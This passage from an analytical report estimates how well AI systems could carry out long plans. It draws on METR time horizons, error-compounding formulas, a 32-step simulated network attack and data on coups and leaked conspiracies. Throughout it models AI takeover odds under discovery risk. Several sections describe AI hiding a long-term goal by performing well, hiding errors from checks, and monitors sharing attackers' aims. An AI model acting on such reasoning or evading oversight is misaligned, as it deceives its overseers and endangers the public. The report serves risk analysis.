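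Barak and Edelman would expect the human-led firm to use AI for those short-term decisions too. This is their best reply, and it means the outcome depends on how good each side's tools are and how well each side uses them. A company that had to check every AI suggestion before acting might grow more slowly, but customers and regulators might prefer a company with people in charge.

### Do better players look further ahead?

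In games, more skilled players seem to plan further ahead, though the link is weaker than one might expect. Adriaan de Groot found that the strongest chess players did not search much deeper than good amateurs, but mainly considered better moves. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) found a clearer effect of depth. It fitted a search model to people's moves in a four-in-a-row board game, and the model that best explained the moves of more experienced players looked further ahead.

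The two results are compatible, since a player who quickly discards bad moves can follow the good ones further with the same effort. Better judgement may therefore come first and make deeper search possible. The chess network that plays at grandmaster level without explicit search is an extreme case of relying on judgement.

Chess also tests whether people with AI tools can compete against AI alone. According to Barak and Edelman, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero and the jump in the strength of chess programs, presumably because the human had nothing left to contribute. Barak and Edelman expect AI to displace people more slowly, if at all, in business or politics, where chance and the number of participants make long calculations less useful. Still,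 the chess teams show that a partnership between humans and AI can work well for years and then stop being useful.

Comparing people's and AI systems' forecasts of real events over different time horizons would be more informative. For today's models, the comparison can cover only short horizons, because nobody can score a 2026 model's prediction about 2031 until then. Testing the model on past events would be quicker, but it may have read about the outcomes during training.

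The same delay makes distant forecasting hard to train. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a solution for models that pursue only results that someone can check soon after they answer. The model predicts its own next forecast instead of the distant event. Developers reward each forecast based on how well it matches the next one, and the last forecast based on how well it matches what happened.

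Suppose a model has to predict in January whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by April. In February it will put the chance at 80% if a committee has supported the treaty and 30% if it has not. If the committee is as likely to support the treaty as not, the best forecast in January is 55%. In March the model will be predicting a vote only a few weeks away.

This method could train a short-term system to give long-term advice, the kind of tool Barak and Edelman want people to have. But small errors could accumulate along the chain. If every forecast were three points too optimistic about the one after it, the first of ten would be about thirty points too high. The method also could not supply information that does not yet exist. If ratification depended on an election that nobody could predict, the forecasts would barely change until the results came in.

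### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman also argue that AI systems will mostly learn from short tasks and will therefore tend to have short-term goals. One reason is that long tasks give a learner little feedback. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of ten-step attempts reach the reward, but only about 0.5% of fifty-step attempts do. A program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in the real world.

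This obstacle has turned out to be less severe than it looked in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Companies have since used it widely to train language models in mathematics and programming, where software can check many of the results. These models also already know a great deal when the training begins, which helps. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, instead of 10%, about 61% of fifty-action attempts succeed.

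Barak and Edelman think that experience on the job is unlikely to change an AI system's goals much, because training contains so much more material. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training data would be equivalent to about 500,000 years of work (the essay's figure of five million is an arithmetic error).

One example is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test. If it later writes the tests as well, it could write a faulty test, accept a low reward on the present task, and collect easy rewards on all the later ones. But if training has rewarded each task separately, the system has not learned to give up reward on one task to gain more on the next. Language models behave in a similar way. A model that repeated the word "blah" could soon predict its own next word very easily, but GPT-3 did not do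 this, because its training rewarded it for predicting text that people had written.

Critics have described two ways long-term goals might arise anyway. In one, a system happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and realises that further training could remove it. Performing well on every short task would protect the goal, so the developers would see the behaviour they wanted. This could happen even if the system was no better than people at long-term planning, because it would only have to understand that good results protect its goal.

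In the other, the developers create the goal themselves by correcting bad behaviour. Suppose an AI programmer hides errors from the day's checks, and the developers discover and penalise this a week later. The system might learn to stop hiding errors, or it might learn to hide them well enough that nobody notices within a week, which means caring about what happens next week. If the developers then penalise tricks they discover after a month or a year, the systems that survive the process could be the ones that plan furthest ahead.

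Barak and Edelman note that the loss of control they dispute would require every powerful system to develop roughly the same long-term goal. Otherwise, people could use the systems without long-term goals to control the rest. That is reassuring if people can tell which systems have such goals, but a system that hides its goal by doing good work would be hard to identify.

In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner describes a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of its long-term effects. The rewards for later steps do not affect the reward for the current one, so an AI trained this way gains nothing by tampering with its reward now to score better later. Lindner says it could still use bad means to win approval within a single step. The method also limits the AI to steps whose value the overseer can recognise,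 so in chess it would miss some queen sacrifices. If Barak and Edelman are right about unpredictability, this limit would reduce the AI's performance very little outside games.

In his later writing, Barak is less confident that things will work out by themselves. He argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that AI safety will not be solved on its own, but also that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that does not share human goals.

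### Repairing an agreement and repairing a plot

Treaty drafters cannot predict the next thirty years, but if the treaty has a review clause, they mainly need terms that both countries can accept until the next review. If a fishing agreement runs into trouble, each country has some reason to help repair it, because each would lose if it failed. An AI adviser would be most useful for medium-term questions, such as how the other government will respond to a quota and whether the quota will still be tolerable in three years.

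Someone planning a takeover can also revise the plan as events unfold, as Cortés did, but can expect the other side to make every setback worse. A long, elaborate plan would be especially fragile, because each unexpected response could spoil later steps. A capable AI would presumably know this. Critics of the essay point out that if long plans work badly, a superior agent will choose short, simple ones in areas where it has a large advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

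Barak and Edelman themselves say AI is likely to excel at hacking and technological research. If a takeover depends mostly on those skills, the difficulty of predicting politics ten years ahead offers little protection.

A simple contest shows how much a short-term advantage could matter. Suppose an AI competes against its opponents in a series of independent rounds and has a 55% chance of winning each one. Neither side looks beyond the current round, and the first to get ten rounds ahead wins the contest. The AI wins the contest about 88% of the time. With a 60% chance of winning each round, it wins the contest about 98% of the time.

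A takeover attempt is unlikely to start on such even terms, because people begin with control of the buildings, the electricity and the law. Suppose the AI must still get ten rounds ahead, but people can shut it down as soon as it falls two behind. With a 55% chance of winning each round, it succeeds about 36% of the time. If people's own AI tools reduce its chance of winning each round to 50%, it succeeds about 17% of the time.

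Barak and Edelman hope for something like this last case. They suggest using short-term AI to write much more software whose security people can prove mathematically, which would also help against human criminals. But such proofs cover only what the designers thought to specify, and proving a program correct does not rule out an attack through faulty hardware. It is harder still to specify exactly what it would mean for a laboratory to be secure against a new virus. People might also come to depend on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and the monitoring systems would be little help if they shared the attackers' aims.

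## How quickly do errors add up over a long plan?

In the contests just described, an AI could lose several rounds and still win, but a plan made of dependent steps fails if any step fails. As software tasks get longer, the success rates of AI systems fall more slowly than the simplest formula predicts. But a takeover might need a much longer plan than anything researchers have measured, and estimates for plans of that length differ enormously.

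### The simplest formula

If every step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability

S = pⁿ.

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p.

| Chance of success at each step | Steps possible at 50% overall | Steps possible at 80% overall | Steps possible at 99% overall |
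|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 | 10 |

In each row, the error rate is a tenth of that in the row above, so plans can be about ten times as long. An agent whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.9% scores only slightly higher on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete is still growing quickly.

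The last column matters for an AI that is fairly content with its position and so needs a very reliable plan. A plan with a 99% chance of overall success can have only about 1/69 as many steps as one with a 50% chance.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Experiments with language models contradict both assumptions.

### Following a plan that is already given

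Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a plan it is given. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

All but the two smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept that chance above 50% for 68 turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at the start.

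Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, which could have happened because the text in front of the model was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the beginning even when the history had no errors, so length caused some of the decline. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors made them worse too. The researchers suggest that errors lead to more errors because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

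Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models remained steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Deleting the history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their own work helped only partly.

In a separate test, models received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, these results imply accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per addition. These percentages are rough, because a model can split a long sum into parts instead of adding the numbers one after another.

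Sinha and colleagues counted a run as a failure from its first mistake, even if the model could have corrected it. This scoring makes sense for a plan whose errors are fatal, but it would be much too harsh for a negotiation, where a party that makes a bad offer can usually follow it with a better one.

### When a few steps cause most of the failures

If seeing its own history makes a model perform worse, one remedy is to hide that history. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models received the winning strategy in advance, so again they only had to carry it out.

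In the strictest version, a fresh copy of the model made each move and was given only the current position. This generally worked better than having one copy play the whole game. But a copy without a record of the earlier moves could not detect a mistake in them, so every error became permanent.

Having several copies of the model vote on each move helped on Tower of Hanoi, where errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. If each copy is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is right about 97% of the time. On Checkers Jumping, most moves were easy, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few of them, and voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If each copy has a 40% chance of choosing the right move and all the copies that get it wrong choose the same move, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three copies and only about 2% of the time with 101.

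Pushkin and Abbé's method uses lookahead for the hard moves. When the copies disagree about a move, the model plays out eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the researchers count what these longer attempts imply for the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini finished 76% of its games with this method and none with simple voting.

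GPT-5.2's results show that the number of steps may be a poor measure of difficulty. With simple voting, it finished none of the games with 15 pieces a side, which take 255 moves, but 96% of those with 16, which take 288. With lookahead, it finished all of them.

An average error rate can give a poor estimate of a long plan's chance of success. If a plan has 200 steps, and 199 of them each succeed 99.9% of the time while one succeeds 30% of the time, the average chance of success per step is about 99.55%. Raising that average to the 200th power gives 41% for the whole plan, but the true figure is 25%. Halving the error rate on the 199 easy steps would raise it only to about 27%, while finding a way to avoid the hard step would raise it to about 82%.

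Different models failed on largely different moves in these puzzles. A group of different models might therefore get past a step that would stop one of them working alone. In a takeover, this would favour several AI systems acting together, if they could reach an agreement and keep it.

### How METR measures time horizons

Steps are harder to count in ordinary work than in a puzzle, because a "step" might be a keystroke or a month of research. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and reads the time horizon off the curve.

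A model with a two-hour horizon may complete some two-hour tasks every time and others never, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also doesn't count work as a long task just because its separate parts add up to a long time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault. A takeover plan might contain both kinds of work, and many copies of an AI could divide the separable part among themselves.

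Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

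Horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter than at 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

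The human times are one source of error. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon might really be 7 hours or 37.

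The choice of tasks probably matters more. METR's original tasks have clear goals that software can check, and AI systems did worse on messier ones. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bargaining and seizing power both depend on judging people's intentions, which software cannot check.

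In some fields, the time a task takes people may say little about whether an AI can do it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left material out of its main analysis when human time and AI success were too weakly related for a time horizon to be meaningful. Nobody has measured time horizons for negotiation or for taking over institutions, so it is unknown whether they would be meaningful there.

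Horizons appear much shorter in records of real work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes inside Google.

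Part of the gap comes from whose working time is counted. METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's estimate may assume someone who already knows the project and works several times faster. Naam cites an estimate that this could make a tenfold difference. Even a tenfold difference would turn 16 minutes into less than three hours, still short of the 4 hours METR measured for an older model.

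### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

A time horizon is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. The agent's chance of finishing a longer task depends on how quickly its success rate falls with task length. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The 50% horizon is then like a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

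Ord noticed that people did not fit this pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives (the paper mistakenly gives 6.25%). Their actual success rate was still above 20%.

Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard rate to change. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

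S = 0.5ˣ, where x = (t/H)ᵏ.

The number k is called the shape. At k = 1 the hazard rate is constant, and the formula becomes Ord's. Below 1 the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. This evidence changed Ord's mind in February 2026, and he gives 0.6 as a typical value for AI agents.

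For a task twice as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 25% with a constant hazard rate, 35% with a shape parameter of 0.6 and 41% with a shape parameter of 0.37.

Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one (a shape below 1) with the same 50% horizon means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate could do tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. At a shape of 0.6, the task length for the same reliability would fall to about 50 seconds.

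OpenAI's figures for real research also fit a falling hazard rate. With a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks should succeed on about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. Treating its two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives a shape parameter of roughly 0.44 and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, which is roughly similar to Naam's estimate.

But success rates can fall slowly even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Ord and Hamilton inferred the hazard rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, and those tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance, the average hazard rate starts at 10.5%. After ten hours, most attempts at hard tasks have failed, and the average for the remaining attempts has fallen to about 3%. Yet an agent in the middle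 of a hard task still has a 20% chance of failing in the next hour. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper. If it explains much of the pattern, a lower shape parameter would be a poor guide to a takeover, which is presumably one of the hard tasks.

### A 16-hour horizon and a year of work

The table shows the chance of success each curve implies at three other task lengths for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The pay negotiation at the start of this report needed about 100 hours of skilled work, and 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work for one person. The last column uses a logistic curve, as METR does, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds of success fall by a factor of four each time the task becomes five times longer.

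| Length of task | Constant hazard rate | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 1.3% | 12% | 26% | 17% |
| 2,000 hours | 2 in 10³⁸ | 3.5 in a million | 1.6% | 1.5% |

At four hours the estimates are so close that it would be hard to tell the curves apart with a modest amount of data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better. At 2,000 hours, success is practically impossible under a constant hazard rate, while the logistic curve gives a 1 in 65 chance. An AI with a great deal to gain might consider that chance worth taking, and a thousand separate attempts would almost certainly include a success.

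The figures in the bottom row are not forecasts. A 2,000-hour plan is 125 times as long as the tasks at which METR's measurements became unreliable in May. Those were self-contained software tasks, so a curve fitted to them can't show how often an AI would misjudge a general or a board of directors.

In the 100-hour row, the agent has at most a 26% chance of completing the pay negotiation, yet language models bargaining in pairs nearly always reach a deal. The gap exists partly because those experiments were much shorter than 100 hours. More fundamentally, METR's tasks end in a result that is right or wrong, whereas many different pay agreements would satisfy both the union and the employer, and they can keep negotiating after one refuses an offer. A takeover might also have many acceptable outcomes and second chances, in which case these curves would underestimate its chance of success.

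### What a second route is worth

Suppose a plan has ten stages, and the agent has a 70% chance of getting through each. The whole plan succeeds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the time. If the agent has m independent ways of completing each stage, it fails there only when all of them fail, so the chance of success becomes

S = [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]ⁿ.

With two ways of completing each stage, the plan succeeds 39% of the time. With three, it succeeds 76% of the time.

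The options help this much only if they are available at every stage. If the agent instead prepared three separate ten-stage plans and could not switch between them, there would be only an 8% chance that at least one succeeded. Replanning gives an agent options at every stage, since it can keep what it has already achieved and look for another way through the next stage.

Options are rarely independent, however. A company's security team might block three ways into its network with one update. Suppose that at each stage there is a 15% chance that an event defeats all three options, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each option still works 70% of the time, but the plan now succeeds 19% of the time instead of 76%. If the options always succeed or fail together, the figure returns to 2.8%. Copies of a model tended to make the same mistake on hard moves in Checkers Jumping, which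 is why the votes on those moves failed.

Links between stages raise the overall chance of success. Someone who gives an AI a 70% chance at each stage may be unsure how capable it is. If the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance at each stage, or weak, with a 41% chance, the average is 70%. But the strong AI completes all ten stages 90% of the time and the weak one almost never does, so the overall chance is 45%. An AI that has completed the first five stages is probably strong.

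This arithmetic bears on a dispute about estimates of AI risk. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, beginning with a 65% chance that sufficiently capable AI would be possible by 2070, and reached about a 5% chance of catastrophe. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised this way of reasoning as the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a middling probability. Six stages at 60% each give a combined probability of 4.7%, while six at 80% give 26%, and few people can judge the difference between 60% and 80% on questions like these.

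Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and if the stages cover every route to the outcome. Carlsmith's probabilities were conditional in this way, so the more serious doubt is whether people can imagine the earlier stages vividly enough to adjust their estimates for the later ones. His stages also describe how the world might develop, including what developers do, and are not a list of actions an AI must perform without error.

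For plans that an AI carries out itself, critics of multiplying stage probabilities are right that a long list of stages proves little. A sceptic has to show that some stages have no substitute. *AI 2027* has one such stage, the committee vote, and most of its later stages probably have several alternatives. But anyone who claims that an AI would have many routes has to show that no single countermeasure would block most of them. Ten routes that each have a 10% chance of success give a 65% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only a 10% chance if they all depend on the same weakness.

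### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, built a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This is closer to part of a takeover than arithmetic puzzles are. An AI model completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 runs in one evaluation and in 6 of 10 in a later one.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts would imply a 96.3% chance of completing each step, since 0.963³² is about 0.3. Succeeding in 6 of 10 would imply 98.4%. The error rate per step would have fallen by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. Even at the lower error rate, an attack ten times as long would succeed only about 0.6% of the time.

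Ten runs are too few to establish these figures firmly. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily produce either result. The steps also probably differ in difficulty, and a failed run may have stopped at one hard step that the model would fail on again.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so the model could try again after a wrong password or a failed method. The 98.4% is therefore its chance of eventually getting through a step, after any number of such errors. On a network with active defenders, some of those errors would be terminal failures because they would lead the defenders to discover the model.

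## What does the need to stay undetected add?

The need for secrecy turns small mistakes into terminal failures, and it also means that a step can expose the plan even when it goes exactly as intended. If every step carries even a small risk of discovery, and discovery always ends the attempt, a long plan is very unlikely to succeed. But human plotters have often needed secrecy for only part of their plans, and discovery doesn't always lead to a lasting halt. In 2026, OpenAI paused training when it discovered that its AI systems had acted outside their instructions, then resumed it within weeks.

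### A small risk at every step

Suppose an agent makes an ordinary error at 3% of its steps and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.3% of steps then end in a terminal failure. Now suppose that at each step there is also a 2% chance that someone discovers the plan and stops it. If e is the error rate, r the share of errors the agent repairs and q the chance of discovery, the chance of completing n steps is

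S = [(1 − e(1 − r)) × (1 − q)]ⁿ.

| Errors repaired | Chance of discovery per step | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% | 0.01% |
| 90% | None | 91% | 41% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 68% | 2% |
| All | 2% | 55% | 0.2% |

The agent has an even chance of completing about 230 steps when it doesn't need to stay undetected, but only about 30 when it does. Getting better at repairing errors hardly helps, since even an agent that repaired every error would complete 30 secret steps only 55% of the time. An AI system could therefore become very reliable at long, ordinary tasks, including negotiations, and still be poor at long, secret ones.

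### Changing the assumptions

The risk of discovery may grow with each step, because every action can leave a trace. Suppose the risk is 0.1% at the first step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, reaching 3% at the thirtieth. A 30-step plan then succeeds 57% of the time, slightly more often than with a constant 2% risk. But a 100-step plan succeeds only 0.4% of the time, compared with about 10% at the constant rate.

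The risk of discovery could also fall as the agent gains influence. In Yampolskiy's scenario, people come to depend on the AI too heavily to resist it, so discovering its plans late would help them little. Suppose the risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth with each step, so that most of it comes early. The chance that nobody ever discovers the plan in time is then about 67%, however long the plan is, and a 300-step plan succeeds 27% of the time instead of 0.1%.

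The risk of detection applies only during the covert phase. If only the first 30 steps of a 300-step plan require secrecy, the plan succeeds 22% of the time. However, an agent that stops hiding can expect open resistance. If that resistance tripled the rate of terminal errors to 0.9% per step over the remaining 270 steps, the chance of success would drop to about 4%.

The need for secrecy also makes alternatives less valuable. In the earlier ten-stage example, having three ways through each stage instead of one raised the chance of success from 2.8% to 76%, assuming that a failed attempt didn't affect later ones. If each failure has a 20% chance of exposing the plan, three ways per stage raise the overall chance only to 38%, and if the risk is 50%, only to 14%. An officer who invites the wrong colleague to join a coup may be reported before he can ask anyone else, whereas David Ellison could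 approach another senator after one turned him down.

Some risks, such as discovery, depend on how much time passes rather than how many steps the agent takes. Yampolskiy's patient AI, in the earlier example, had a 40% chance of success this year and a 50% chance next year. Even if it doesn't mind waiting, it should wait only if the chance of discovery during the year is below 20%, because 80% of 50% is 40%. Once its chance of success is 90% and another year would add one percentage point, the limit is about 1.1%. Waiting for decades makes sense only for an AI that is almost certain nobody will discover it.

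### How long can people keep a secret?

The 2% in these examples is invented, and real rates are hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate one for human conspiracies. He assumed that each of N people has the same small chance p of leaking the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak exposes it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

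φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt).

This is a constant hazard rate, like the one Ord first proposed for AI agents. Grimes estimated p from three exposed conspiracies, assuming that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was.

| Case | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
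| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then used the lowest of these rates, which is the most favorable to conspirators. At that rate, a group that wants no more than a 5% chance of exposure can have at most about 2,500 members if it must keep its secret for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. In each case, the number of members times the number of years is about 12,500, so halving the membership roughly doubles the time available. But at the FBI rate, the five-year limit would be only about 42 people.

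The formula is unrealistic for very large groups. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the formula gives a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37% chance of lasting a year. The flaw barely matters for groups the size of most plots.

The estimate of p is a more serious problem. Hagen points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes had only three cases, which were very different from each other and had all been exposed. Nobody can count the conspiracies that remain secret, and leaving them out makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are.

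Grimes also counted an institution's whole staff as conspirators, which has the opposite effect. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known. If 300 people knew, the leak rate per person would be about a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged that studying only exposed conspiracies might bias his estimate upwards, but thought his other choices more than made up for it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

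The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret in the ordinary sense, since its researchers published their findings in medical journals. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these three cases had found out what others were doing and were not conspirators themselves. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that they worked for the institutions concerned, but the number of employees in a position to find out is still unknown.

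The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Its graphs showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, although an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol observed that survival models with changing risks had been in print since 1972. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with the sum of the risk over time, ∫φ(s)ds from 0 to t. The main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

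The philosopher David Coady makes another objection, which Hagen also presents and which matters more for takeover. He notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. A takeover would still have succeeded if everyone learned about it the day after. Even earlier exposure may not stop a plot, since people often disbelieve a leak or feel unable to act on it.

It is unclear what leak rate would apply to AI systems. Grimes's formula assumes that people leak independently of one another, but copies of one AI model would have so much in common that most of them might report a plot, or none might. The formula also covers only leaks from inside the group, but the people affected by an AI's actions may notice them.

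### What happens to coups?

Coups resemble an AI takeover more than most conspiracies do, because the plotters want power and face arrest if their plan comes out too early. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, identified 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove a country's leader illegally. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of 1991 failed by this standard because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

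The 49.7% success rate would probably be lower if it included plots that never reached an open attempt. Powell and Thyne left these out, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. In October 2000, for instance, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had tried to seize power. The rate therefore covers only plotters who reached the end of the covert phase. It may change, since Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions to their data in August 2026.

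The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center counts plots that the authorities broke up during planning. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 such conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. About 76% of the recorded plots reached the point of an attempt. However, the list must be missing plots that the plotters quietly abandoned, and it may include some that governments made up.

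That 76% cannot be converted into a discovery rate because these counts do not show how long the plotters had to hide. A 5% risk of discovery each month would give 76% after about five and a half months, and a 1% monthly risk would give it after about 28 months.

The dates are known for Portugal's 1974 coup. Discontented officers began meeting in September 1973 and overthrew the government on 25 April 1974, so they had to avoid being stopped for about seven months. In March, one regiment moved too early and the government arrested about 200 men. The other officers went ahead five weeks later and succeeded. Partial discovery did not stop them, perhaps because the government did not find out, or did not believe, how many officers were involved.

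Coups also show that seizing power doesn't always require a long plan. Many plotters already command troops near the capital, so they can skip most of the steps an outsider would need. But coup leaders who have held power for seven days can still lose it, and they usually depend on civil servants, soldiers and taxpayers who could turn against them.

### When negotiators need secrecy

In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began secret talks in Norway with representatives of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Fafo, a research institute there, hosted them. Israeli law had prohibited contact with the PLO until that month. Israeli officials joined the talks in May. The two sides completed an agreement on 20 August, exchanged letters of recognition on 9 September and signed the agreement in Washington four days later. The talks had stayed secret for about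 seven months, as long as the Portuguese officers' preparations had taken.

Exposure in the first few months might have done little damage, because the Israeli government could have said that the academics did not speak for it. By the summer, exposure would have done more damage, because opponents on both sides would have had time to organise against the unfinished terms, and either leadership might have felt forced to deny the talks and withdraw.

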